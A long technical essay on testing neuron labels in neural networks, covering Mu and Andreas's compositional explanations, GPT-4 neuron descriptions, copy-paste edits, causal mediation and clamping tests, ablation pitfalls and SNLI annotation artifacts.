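In Huang and colleagues' test, descriptions with higher scores from GPT-4 were not more reliable, with a correlation of −0.1 between the score and F1. A weak correlation is partly expected because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, but the researchers also give an example of how the score can fail to reflect a serious error.

Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The score comes from ten text excerpts, five that activate the neuron most and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so only the random five could expose the mistake. If a proportion $p$ of the corpus's excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

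$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", that chance is about 0.5%. The label will almost certainly get a perfect score, but its precision is 0.5 if half the test inputs contain "2000" and half contain "2001". Someone who tested the label by pasting a year into a sentence would conclude that it was right if they used "2000" and wrong if they used "2001".

Oikarinen and colleagues later found, similarly, that evaluations using only top-activating and random inputs failed the sanity checks that IoU passed. But correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision–recall curve) did better overall than IoU on neurons whose correct explanation was known.

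Mu and Andreas calculate IoU over the whole probing dataset, so every annotated example of a wrong term lowers the formula's score. But a rare concept covers so few positions that wrongly including it hardly changes the score. A successful edit with one term of an OR formula therefore doesn't support the other terms, and each needs its own test.

Formulas are at least less vague than GPT-4's descriptions. More than 30% of those descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues point out that nobody can say exactly what "pizza and related food items" includes. But a formula can still be unclear on an edited image, because many concepts in the formulas are scenes, and Broden's scene annotations cover the entire picture. If someone pastes a row of washing machines onto a forest path, it is unclear whether any part of the image counts as "laundromat".

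### Concepts that nobody annotated

A formula can use only the concepts in the probing dataset. La Rosa and Gilpin note that the connectives OR, AND and AND NOT can't make a formula true at a position where all of its concepts are absent. So if a neuron fires at a position with no annotation, every possible formula will be wrong there.

When a concept is missing from the annotations, the search returns annotated concepts that overlap with it. Mu and Andreas believe this happened when the search labelled a detector of vertical rails "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". They interpret another neuron, labelled "boxing ring OR corral OR bleachers", as detecting fences and horizontal lines.

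Even when the right concept has been annotated, the formula may leave it out. Mu and Andreas describe Unit 32 as detecting red things, and its best one-concept label is "red", with an IoU of 0.045. Its best three-concept formula, "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", has a higher IoU of 0.058 but doesn't include the colour. A person using the shorter label would paste in any red object, but a person using the longer one might paste in a boxing ring with blue ropes and find that it had no effect.

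*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) partly solves this by using segmentation models to mark where concepts appear, so researchers aren't limited to the concepts that human annotators outlined. They could add "vertical rails", but they would have to think of it first, and the segmentation model would have to recognise rails reliably.

### Activations below the threshold

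For image neurons, Mu and Andreas's formulas describe only the top 0.5% of activations. Weaker activations also affect the class score, because the network averages the neuron's activations over all 49 grid positions.

Suppose a neuron's threshold is 8 and its class weight is 0.34. One pasted object raises the activation from 0 to 12 at five positions, and another raises it from 0 to 6 at twenty positions.

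| Object | Neuron counts as on? | Rise in average activation | Rise in class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 60/49 = 1.22 | 0.42 |
| Second | No | 120/49 = 2.45 | 0.83 |

The second object has twice the effect on the class score, although the neuron never counts as on under the formula. The reverse can happen when an edit is meant to switch a neuron off. If recolouring the water lowers an activation from 10 to 7, the neuron counts as off but still contributes 70% as much as before.

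To find out what neurons respond to when they activate weakly, La Rosa and colleagues sorted each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a separate formula for each range. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Another responded to streets in every range, but in more specific settings as the activation rose. In preliminary experiments, they found that the network uses several of these ranges in its decisions.

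Mu and Andreas judged 31% of neurons polysemantic from their highest activations. When La Rosa and colleagues considered all five activation ranges, the figure was about 85%. They warn that these judgements are subjective, and the lowest range probably inflates the figure. In 93% of the neurons they inspected, the formula for the lowest range was generic, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and untrained networks produced the same sort of formula. The middle ranges are more concerning because their formulas usually name specific things that the standard label leaves out.

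The sentence network doesn't have this problem, because its formulas cover weak activations as well as strong ones.

### Labels that change with the data

The probing dataset affects a label even when the network stays the same. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. In questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

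The researchers repeated this with other neurons and four collections of text. Two people looked at each set of ten top sentences, and both found a pattern in 80% of them, compared with 14% for sets of random sentences. But the patterns often changed from one collection to another, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

Random mixtures of neurons produced patterns just as often as single neurons did (82%). By contrast, Bau and colleagues found that rotating AlexNet's neurons destroyed most of the matches with human concepts. The two studies used different tests, but a person looking for patterns in BERT's top sentences can evidently find them even when the neuron isn't special.

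Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that the illusion arises mainly because each collection covers only a small part of the possible English sentences and because BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together. The ten sentences that most activate a neuron may therefore be neighbours that share a topic, even if the neuron doesn't represent that topic.

They found some associations that were not illusions. They divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one band to the next. It did for 23–30% of the neuron–word pairs within any one collection, but for only 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce.

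*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that this problem is smaller for neurons that promote one particular next word, especially when the examples come from varied sources. It accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

An edited input is like a new dataset with one example. The label is less likely to fail on Mu and Andreas's sentence edits, because "5 women sit around a table near a couch" is much like the photo captions from which they derived the labels. An igloo in a corridor is much less like the images in Broden. Mu and Andreas's IoU scores also use the whole probing dataset rather than ten top examples, so a cluster of similar inputs is less likely to skew them. This doesn't help with kinds of input that the dataset lacks.

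#### Small changes to the images

Tiny changes to the probing images can change a neuron's label. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added random noise to the images but left the network unchanged. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, changed the labels of up to 28% of neurons in the deeper layers.

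They also designed an attack that makes small, bounded changes to an image's pixels. It lowers a neuron's activation where its current concept appears and raises it where a different, chosen concept appears. By altering fewer than 10% of the probing images, they changed the labels of more than 80% of neurons. One neuron's label changed from "buses" to "beds".

The 80% figure is close to a worst case, because an algorithm chose the changes to mislead the labelling method, which a person pasting in a cradle isn't trying to do. The result for random noise is more relevant, but it doesn't mean that 28% of the labels were badly wrong, because when two concepts have nearly the same IoU, a small change can reverse their order, and the new label may be almost as good as the old one. Srivastava and colleagues tested Network Dissection and MILAN, not logical formulas, but they point out that formulas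 depend on the same thresholds and probing images, so similar problems are likely.

### What an edit changes besides the concept

The edit in a copy-paste example is an intervention, because someone deliberately changes the input and observes the result, but it is confounded because it changes several things at once. Pasting an igloo into a corridor adds a white surface, a curved outline, a dark doorway and a sharp edge where the igloo meets the corridor. Any of these could activate the neuron, though none appears in the label.

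GPT-4 described one GPT-2 XL neuron as responding to days of the week. Huang and colleagues found that the neuron also fired consistently on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", and that it didn't fire on days of the week when "on" was missing. If someone tested the label by adding "on Wednesday" to a sentence, the neuron would probably fire and the label would seem right, but the edit adds "on" as well as the day. Testing "on Facebook" and "Wednesday is my day off" would reveal the problem.

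The vertical-rails neuron may be a similar case, because a cradle with bars would activate it even if its printed formula were wrong. The table shows what each description of the neuron predicts for four objects that someone might paste into the street image.

| Pasted object | If the neuron detects vertical rails | If "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cradle with bars | On | On |
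| Section of fence | On | Off |
| Cradle with solid sides | Off | On |
| Wooden box | Off | Off |

Only the fence and the solid cradle can help us tell the two descriptions apart. Mu and Andreas used a cradle with bars, so the model's error doesn't favor either description, however surprising it was.

The rails description is not certain either. Broden has annotations for "fence" and "railing", which appear in the formulas of other neurons but not in this one's. They may have been left out because the formula has only three concepts, or because they include too many objects without vertical bars. One could easily check how strongly the neuron responds to fences and railings in unedited photographs.

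The correct description matters to someone trying to fix the network, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to fool it. An engineer who believed the formula might add photographs of cradles in streets to the training data, correctly labelled as streets. The network could then learn to ignore cradles but still mistake a street with a fence for a fire escape.

An object's surroundings can also affect the neuron. La Rosa and colleagues hid everything in an image except the regions that matched a neuron's formula, then compared the neuron's activations before and after. For Mu and Andreas's formulas, the average cosine similarity was 0.57 in ResNet-18 and 0.23 in AlexNet, where 1 means the pattern of activations was the same. An object that activates a neuron in its usual setting may therefore not do so elsewhere. This test is also confounded, because a mostly blank image is itself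 unusual. It may miss some changes too, since cosine similarity stays at 1 if every activation halves.

### Measuring the neuron and matching the object

The simplest remedy is to record the neuron's activation on the edited input as well as the model's answer. Mu and Andreas didn't report the activation for any of their edits, but anyone with their network and images could measure it by running the model again.

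For images, the experimenter should check where the neuron is active as well as how strongly. If the "ice" label is right, the new activation should appear on the igloo and not elsewhere in the corridor. The precision of this check is limited because each of the activation grid's seven columns covers 32 pixels of a 224-pixel-wide image, so it may be impossible to tell a small object from its pasted edge.

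An activation on the igloo still doesn't show that ice is the reason. For that, the experimenter needs matched objects, which share the igloo's colour or shape but not the concept. One could be a plain grey patch with the same outline, and another a white dome-shaped tent. With $a$ as the neuron's average activation, the total rise divides into three parts:

$$a_{\text{igloo}} - a_{\text{original}} = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{original}}) + (a_{\text{tent}} - a_{\text{patch}}) + (a_{\text{igloo}} - a_{\text{tent}})$$

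The first part is the effect of pasting any object of that shape, including its edge and the background it hides. The second is the additional effect of a white dome, and the third is the remaining effect of the igloo.

Suppose the activation is 0.4 for the original corridor, 0.7 with the patch, 2.1 with the tent and 2.4 with the igloo. The igloo raises the activation by 2.0, but the patch accounts for 0.3 of that and the white dome for another 1.4, which leaves only 0.3 specific to the igloo. "White domes" would then be a better label for the neuron than "ice", even though the model might well output "clean room" as predicted.

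One matched object is not enough, because a tent has seams and fabric folds that an igloo lacks, and these could raise or lower the activation on their own. Using several igloos and several white domes would make the result less likely to depend on one picture. The experimenter should also try ice that isn't white or dome-shaped, such as a clear block, which should work too if the label is correct.

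Edits that change a colour need a different control. If turning greenish water blue lowers the neuron's activation, the experimenter should also try turning the water brown. A similar fall would suggest that the neuron was responding to the original green, or to the recolouring itself, and that "NOT blue" was the wrong description. Turning the rocks blue instead of the water would show whether the neuron is sensitive to blue anywhere in the picture.

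The previous layer can provide further evidence of whether the label still holds. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) studied ResNet neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as lipstick and boars. For each of a neuron's 100 most activating images, they calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed. They then grouped images with similar contributions, which largely separated the unrelated things. A new image can go into the group whose contributions are most similar to its own.

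The same method could show whether a pasted igloo activates the clean-room neuron in the same way as ice in ordinary photographs. It would need a check on how close the match is, because it assigns every image to a group even if none fits well. A close match would support the label, but if the neuron hardly responds to the igloo and the model still classifies the image as "clean room", the edit must have changed the classification in some other way.

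## Does the effect pass through the labelled neuron?

If the ice neuron fires on the pasted igloo, then according to premise 3 its firing changes the class score. But the igloo also changes the activations of many of the other 511 neurons, so testing the premise requires working out how much of the edit's effect on the score passes through the labelled neuron.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

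A mediator is a variable that carries part of a cause's effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin, which is the mediator. A neuron can be a mediator too, because the input affects the neuron and the neuron affects the output.

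They applied this to gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", one version gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the change in the ratio from replacing the word and letting every neuron change with it. The direct effect is the change from replacing the word but holding one neuron at its value for "nurse". The indirect effect is the change from keeping "nurse" but setting only that neuron to its value for "man".

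A researcher can run a network on the same sentence repeatedly and measure all three effects for that one input. A drug trial compares averages across patients because it can't give the same patient both the drug and no drug. *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question* (2019) argues that mediation analysis fails in brains because neuroscientists record only a tiny proportion of the neurons, and the unrecorded ones may be responsible for the effect. Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network.

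The same paper describes two standards that neuroscientists use. Neurons are necessary for a behaviour if it disappears when they are inactive, and sufficient if activating them produces it. In a copy-paste example, the labelled neuron is necessary if holding it at its original value prevents the error on the edited input. It is sufficient if setting it to its value from the edited input produces the error on the original input.

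### Each neuron's share in the last layer

For a last-layer neuron, this takes only arithmetic. Let $\Delta a_n$ be the change that an edit causes in neuron $n$'s average activation. Each class score is a weighted sum plus a constant, and the constant cancels, so the score for class $c$ changes by exactly

$$\Delta s_c = \sum_n w_{n,c}\,\Delta a_n$$

The model's answer depends on the gap between two scores. If $o$ is the original class and $p$ is the predicted new one, the gap changes by

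$$\Delta(s_p - s_o) = \sum_n (w_{n,p} - w_{n,o})\,\Delta a_n$$

Each term is one neuron's share. The same formula works for the labelled layer of the sentence network if we replace the average with the neuron's single activation for each sentence pair.

Mu and Andreas measure a neuron's contribution to a class by its class weight, but the formula also includes the change in the neuron's activation. The neuron with a weight of 0.57 for "fire escape" contributes nothing to the effect of an edit that leaves its activation unchanged. The weights for both classes also matter, as in the blue-water case.

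Suppose the network scores "corridor" 2.5 higher than "clean room" before the edit, and pasting in the igloo shifts the gap by 4.0 towards "clean room". The ice neuron contributes 1.0 of that shift and the other neurons contribute 3.0. If we consider only these two classes, there are four possible combinations of input and neuron value.

| Input | Ice neuron's value | Change in gap | Lead of "clean room" | Answer |
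|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 | −2.5 | corridor |
| With igloo | Edited | 4.0 | +1.5 | clean room |
| With igloo | Original | 3.0 | +0.5 | clean room |
| Original | Edited | 1.0 | −1.5 | corridor |

The model makes the predicted error. The neuron pushes the output in the predicted direction and accounts for a quarter of the change, but the model would have made the same error without it, and the neuron couldn't have caused the error alone.

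More generally, let $m$ be the original lead, $T$ the total change in the gap and $d$ the neuron's share. The answer changes if $T > m$. When it does, the neuron is necessary if $T - d < m$ and sufficient if $d > m$. In the example, the ice neuron's share would have to exceed 1.5 for the neuron to be necessary and 2.5 for it to be sufficient.

Whether the ice neuron is necessary depends on the original lead. Suppose a second photograph of a corridor starts with a lead of 3.5, and the igloo has the same effects as before. The answer still changes, since 4.0 is more than 3.5, but the other neurons' 3.0 is no longer enough without the ice neuron. The neuron is now necessary, although its contribution is the same. An experimenter could make a minor neuron look essential by choosing photographs on which the edit only just works. Reporting the neuron's share of the change over many photographs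 is therefore better than reporting only whether the answer changed.

Percentages can mislead too, because neurons can have opposing effects. If the ice neuron contributed 5.0 and the others a combined −1.0, its share would be 125% of the total change of 4.0.

### Holding the neuron still

In earlier layers, the rest of the network transforms a neuron's activation before it reaches the class scores, so a weight and an activation aren't enough. The researcher has to run the network twice more, in what we can call a clamping test:

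1. Make the edit, but hold the neuron at the value it had on the original input.
2. Keep the original input, but set the neuron to the value it takes on the edited input.

Let $G(x, a)$ be the gap between the two class scores for input $x$ when the neuron has value $a$, and let $x'$ and $a'$ be the edited input and value. Then

$$G(x',a') - G(x,a) = [G(x',a) - G(x,a)] + [G(x,a') - G(x,a)] + I$$

The first bracket is the effect that bypasses the neuron, and the second is the effect of the neuron alone. The interaction, $I$, is always zero in the last layer but may not be in earlier ones. For instance, a later neuron might fire only when the ice neuron and a neuron for white surfaces are both on. Holding the ice neuron fixed would remove that later neuron's whole contribution, while switching on the ice neuron alone would add nothing. Doing only one of the two runs would therefore lead to the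 wrong conclusion. Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects on gender bias added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them because the network isn't linear.

In an earlier convolutional layer, the experimenter has to copy the neuron's whole grid of activations, because later layers are sensitive to position. A Transformer keeps separate activations for each word or word fragment, so inserting "nobody" shifts all the later words, and the two sets of activations no longer line up. Replacing a word with another that takes up the same number of positions avoids this.

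Mu and Andreas report neither run for any of their eight edits. For high-stakes uses such as checking a model for bias, they caution against "relying too heavily on these explanations as causal proof" that the model encodes a concept. They add that the absence of an explanation doesn't prove that the model doesn't encode the concept.

Some later work tests only the link from the input to the neuron. *LINE* (2026) used an image generator to remove the object named in a neuron's label from photographs, leaving the rest of the scene in place, and recorded the neuron's activation before and after. The neurons were in the layer of a ResNet-50 that feeds directly into the class scores, so multiplying each change in activation by the class weights would extend the test to the model's answer with almost no extra computation.

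*What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a student project by Rathi and Yu, is similar to the first clamping run. They added invisible noise to 256 ImageNet photographs so that GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, misclassified all of them. They then ran the network on each altered photograph, restoring one neuron at a time to its value on the clean version, and measured how much of the lost gap between the right and wrong classes this recovered, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

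In one example, the average neuron recovered 0.002 of the gap and the best neuron 0.208. Over all the photographs, the best neuron recovered about 0.2 more than the average one. So even the best of all the convolutional neurons left about four-fifths of the effect in place. Across the 256 photographs, 184 different neurons came top. When the researchers kept the photograph the same and varied the target class, 54 different neurons did.

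An algorithm that adjusts every pixel probably spreads its effect more widely than a pasted igloo, so these figures may understate what a labelled neuron contributes to a copy-paste edit. But they show that one neuron's share can be small even when its effect is easy to detect.

### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues ran the largest test of whether labelled neurons affect a model's answers, using the same GPT-4 descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons as in their test of activations. In their example, a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024 and "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a neuron labelled "years" represents the year the model uses to answer, replacing its value on the first prompt with its value on the second should change the first answer to 2001.

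They chose six concepts that cover 27% of the descriptions: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals. Each concept had two tasks, such as naming a country's capital, converting miles to kilometres or putting a verb in the past tense. For each task, they checked that GPT-2 XL could answer correctly for at least 30 words that fit the concept, then made 256 random pairs of prompts. A swap succeeded if the model gave the answer that belonged to the other prompt.

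They swapped groups of neurons ranging from the top 1% to all of them. They ranked the neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's explanation scores, at random, and by how strongly each neuron fired on words that fit the concept and how weakly it fired on other words.

In Huang and colleagues' plots of success rates, neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations did about as well as neurons chosen at random on most tasks. They did better than random only on numbers, and even there they did far worse than neurons ranked by activations. Swapping all the neurons had an effect on every task. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best matched the concept's words accounted for 80% of that effect. The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way, and they conclude that the explanations have "little to no causal efficacy".

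This result counts against GPT-4's descriptions more than against labels in general. The best ranking was also based on when neurons fire, so that kind of evidence did help to find neurons that affect the answer. Mu and Andreas's formulas are closer to that ranking than to GPT-4's descriptions, because the search scores the formulas by their overlap with annotated words.

The test is also harder to pass than one based on a copy-paste edit, because both prompts in a pair contain a word that fits the label. A neuron that only indicates that a word is a year will have much the same value for 2023 as for 2000, so swapping the two values will do nothing, even if the model relies on that neuron. In the igloo example, the concept is absent from one input and present in the other, so a swap would switch the neuron on. A neuron could therefore fail Huang and colleagues' test and pass the clamping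 test.

### Is a single neuron the right unit?

Huang and colleagues suggest that single neurons may be the wrong thing to label. A model may spread one concept over many neurons and use each neuron for several concepts. If so, changing one neuron will rarely change the answer. Mu and Andreas also accept that labels for single neurons can't capture concepts spread over several. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) surveys interpretability research as a search for the parts of a network that best serve as mediators, with neurons as only one candidate.

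This could explain a failed swap, but the label still doesn't explain the error. If the igloo's effect passes through forty neurons, an accurate label for one of them describes a small part of what happened, and a faithful explanation would have to describe the group.

Single neurons sometimes account for a large share of the effect, even in much bigger networks than Mu and Andreas's. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four language models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They made pairs of statements that differed in one fact, then set selected neurons to the values they had on the other statement. Changing one neuron in Llama-3-8B, or two in each of the other models, removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the effect that the statement's truth had on the answer.

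The labels did a poor job of identifying these neurons. Ahmad and colleagues labelled neurons and other internal directions by the words they promote or suppress in the output, and kept those whose labels included words for truth or falsity. Some of those they kept had no effect on the verdict, and others made the correct verdict less likely.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied groups of 12 neurons in three small language models, using two-step questions such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz ran each two-step question with the 12 neurons set to the values they had on a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer (France) above the final one (Paris). Setting 12 random neurons the same way never had this effect.

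With 12 neurons there are only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ possible subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. A single neuron was enough in 8 of the 28 successful cases, while one case needed eight. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Someone who had found and labelled only one of those subsets could have changed the answer by intervening on it, but their explanation would have missed the other subset.

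As in the corridor example, the size of the original lead seemed to matter. Such separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and calls this finding exploratory. The source of the swapped values also matters. Values from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85–92% of the right answer's lead, so part of the effect came from disrupting the calculation rather than from supplying "France".

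### Why ablation can mislead in earlier layers

Ablation is simpler than clamping because it needs no second input, but it can understate or overstate a neuron's role. It understates the role when later parts of the network compensate for the removal. Suppose a neuron contributes 2.0 to a class score, and removing it causes a later neuron to contribute 1.5 more. The score falls by only 0.5, so the first neuron looks unimportant.

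*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this kind of compensation in a language model. The researchers removed one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and added up the resulting changes in each later layer's direct contribution to the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) points out that if the network compensates perfectly for a component, ablation can't show whether the component was irrelevant or important. In practice, the compensation is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest, so ablation can still find the most important ones, though it may misclassify borderline cases.

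Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, show how large the difference can be. They studied the neurons in layer 9 of a 12-layer version of CLIP, which contribute negligibly to the output directly. When they replaced all their activations with averages and let the later layers respond, the model still classified 52.3% of ImageNet images correctly. When they instead replaced only the neurons' second-order effects, which are their contributions to the output through later attention heads, with averages, accuracy fell to 29.6%.

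Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in the ordinary ablation to self-repair, and they note that many neurons in CLIP encode the same concept. But the gap of 22.7 percentage points doesn't measure self-repair alone, because ordinary ablation also changes what reaches the output through later layers of neurons, and the second-order calculation leaves those routes out. The second-order effects were at least specific enough for them to design images that fool CLIP.

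Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that later components step in after a loss. In their account, some components always push against the neurons that carry the verdict, and removing the verdict signal removes the opposition as well. They tested this by varying the signal gradually instead of deleting it. With $\lambda$ as the strength of the signal, a later component's contribution to the verdict followed

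$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda = 1$ is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. "Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal. A negative $\gamma$ means the component opposes the signal. The measured lines were nearly straight, whereas a backup that switched on only after a loss would produce a flat line followed by a rise. Of the 81 later components examined, 52 reliably opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it.

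On either account, deleting a neuron in an earlier layer also changes other neurons' contributions. This doesn't happen in the last layer, because neurons there don't affect one another and nothing after them can compensate. Premise 3 is therefore unusually easy to test in Mu and Andreas's networks.

#### Zero is not always "off"

Ablation can also overstate a neuron's role, even in the last layer. Suppose the ice neuron's average activation is 2.0 in the original corridor photograph and 3.0 with the igloo added. With a class weight of 0.34, the edit raises the "clean room" score by 0.34 through this neuron. Setting the neuron to zero on the edited photograph lowers the score by 1.02, three times as much, because it also removes what the neuron contributed before the edit.

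In an extreme case, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero in a small language model answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities. This reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also carried over to new questions. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because they hardly varied between questions. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed. Ablation would have appeared to confirm a label such as "Paris" for one of them, even though there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

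### Causal tests of newer labels

Researchers who label the features of sparse autoencoders face the same problem. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that observing activations and outputs can't, in general, determine what an intervention will do. Natural inputs produce only some of the possible combinations of activations. Two models could give identical outputs for all of those combinations, so that no amount of natural data would distinguish them, and still give different outputs for the combination that an intervention creates.

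In one example from Guo and colleagues, the language model Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a standard ranking placed first barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations much less. They picked the example after seeing their results, but their wider tests agree with it. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, the model's gradients correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91–97% of the cases where removal had an effect. A linear model fitted to the observed activations was right in only 17–35%. This is worse than guessing, perhaps partly because the linear model sometimes predicts no change.

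In the last layer of Mu and Andreas's networks, the gradient of a class score with respect to a neuron (for images, its average activation) is the neuron's weight for that class. Multiplying this weight by any change in the neuron therefore gives the exact change in the score. In earlier layers, a gradient gives a quick estimate for every neuron at once, and an experimenter could use these estimates to choose which neurons to clamp. The estimates are less reliable for large changes.

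A causal test of a label should also check that the intervention has the specific effect the label implies. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) does this in a toy model whose true features are known. After matching a learned feature to a true one, the researchers switch the learned feature off on inputs where the true one is present, and force it on where the true one is absent. They compare the change in the intended output with the average change in all the other outputs. Doing both is useful because the matching ignores sign, so a feature and its opposite match equally well even though forcing them on has opposite effects.

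*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) sets similar conditions for features in a physics model. The researchers call a feature causal for a task only if the effect of removing it is large enough, larger than the effect of removing matched controls, and specific to the concept in the label.

The same conditions would suit the ice neuron. Its share of the change in the gap should be larger than the share of neurons with similar activations and class weights but unrelated labels. It should also be larger for an igloo than for matched objects such as the white tent.

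## A mechanism in the model or a correlation in the training data?

Mu and Andreas published the network's answers to their edited inputs but no activations, so the case for their labels depends heavily on premise 4, that there would be little reason to expect the error if the explanation were false. This premise is weakest for the "nobody" edit, because researchers' earlier counts of the words in SNLI gave enough reason by themselves to expect the same error.

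### Four claims

Someone could take the success of the "nobody" edit as support for any of four claims.

| Claim | How to check it | Evidence for "nobody" |
|---|---|---|
| The training data contain the correlation | Count words and answers | Almost every training pair with the word is a contradiction |
| The model relies on the correlation | Run the model on chosen inputs | One edited pair for this network, thousands for others |
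| This neuron carries the effect | Hold the neuron still during the edit | Class weights only |
| The formula states what the neuron computes | Measure the neuron where the formula and rival descriptions disagree | An IoU that doesn't fit the word's frequency |

Each claim needs more evidence than the one before. Checking the first requires only the training data, the second requires running the model, the third requires access to its activations, and the fourth also requires specially designed inputs.

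Evidence for one claim isn't enough to establish the next. A model may ignore a pattern in its training data. If it does rely on "nobody", it may do so through many neurons, with Unit 39 contributing little. Even if Unit 39 accounts for most of the effect, its formula may be wrong, for instance because the unit responds to negation in general.

A correlation in the data and a mechanism in the model can both explain the same error. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its mistakes on the training pairs. If "nobody" nearly always goes with contradiction, a neuron that detects the word and raises the contradiction score will reduce those mistakes. The correlation then explains why the network has such a neuron, which in turn explains how the word changes the answer. The two compete only as ways to predict the error. If word counts are enough to predict it, the error gives us little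 evidence about the neuron.

### Word counts in SNLI

The correlations come from the way people wrote the data. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes how paid workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. Many seem to have used quick tricks. For example, saying that someone is sleeping or that nobody is there contradicts almost any activity.

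The instructions included an example in which the caption was "Two dogs are running through a field" and the contradiction was "The pets are sitting on a couch". Gururangan and colleagues suggest that some of the patterns in the data may come from this example. The contradiction contains the target words of two of the four sentence attacks, "couch" for Unit 133 and "sitting" for Unit 15.

To find the most telling words, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each answer:

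$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})}$$

PMI is zero if the word and the answer are unrelated, and positive if they occur together more often than chance predicts. The researchers added 100 to the raw counts so that rare words wouldn't dominate. If we add 100 to each of a word's three class counts, a word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, gets an estimated contradiction rate of only 105/305, or 34%. "Nobody" and "sleeping" were the two words most associated with contradiction.

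*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that 2,368 of the 2,381 SNLI training pairs containing "nobody" (99.5%) are contradictions.

Weaker associations are everywhere. *Competency Problems* (2021) compares each word's share of an answer, $\hat p$, with the one third that we would expect if the word were uninformative. For a word that occurs $n$ times, the standard test statistic is

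$$z = \frac{\hat p - \tfrac13}{\sqrt{\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac23 \,/\, n}}$$

"Nobody" gets a $z$ of about 68. But a word that occurs 100,000 times, 35% of them in contradictions, still gets 11. That is far beyond chance, though the word hardly helps anyone guess the answer. The test finds many more associated words in SNLI than PMI does. The first claim is therefore true of a great many words, and someone explaining an error afterwards will often find one that fits.

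The patterns are strong enough to classify most pairs without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it got 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) did the same with a BiLSTM, the type of network whose neurons Mu and Andreas later labelled, and reached 69.0%. These models saw only the hypothesis, and a model that sees both sentences might not rely on the same patterns.

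### Do the models use these patterns?

Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. Three leading models that saw both sentences scored 92–93% on the easy pairs but 69–73% on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that such models rely heavily on patterns in the hypothesis.

The scores on the hard pairs also count against the strongest version of that conclusion. The hypothesis-only classifier gets every hard pair wrong by definition, so a model that answered the same way would score zero. The three models scored above zero, so they must have learned a good deal from the premise.

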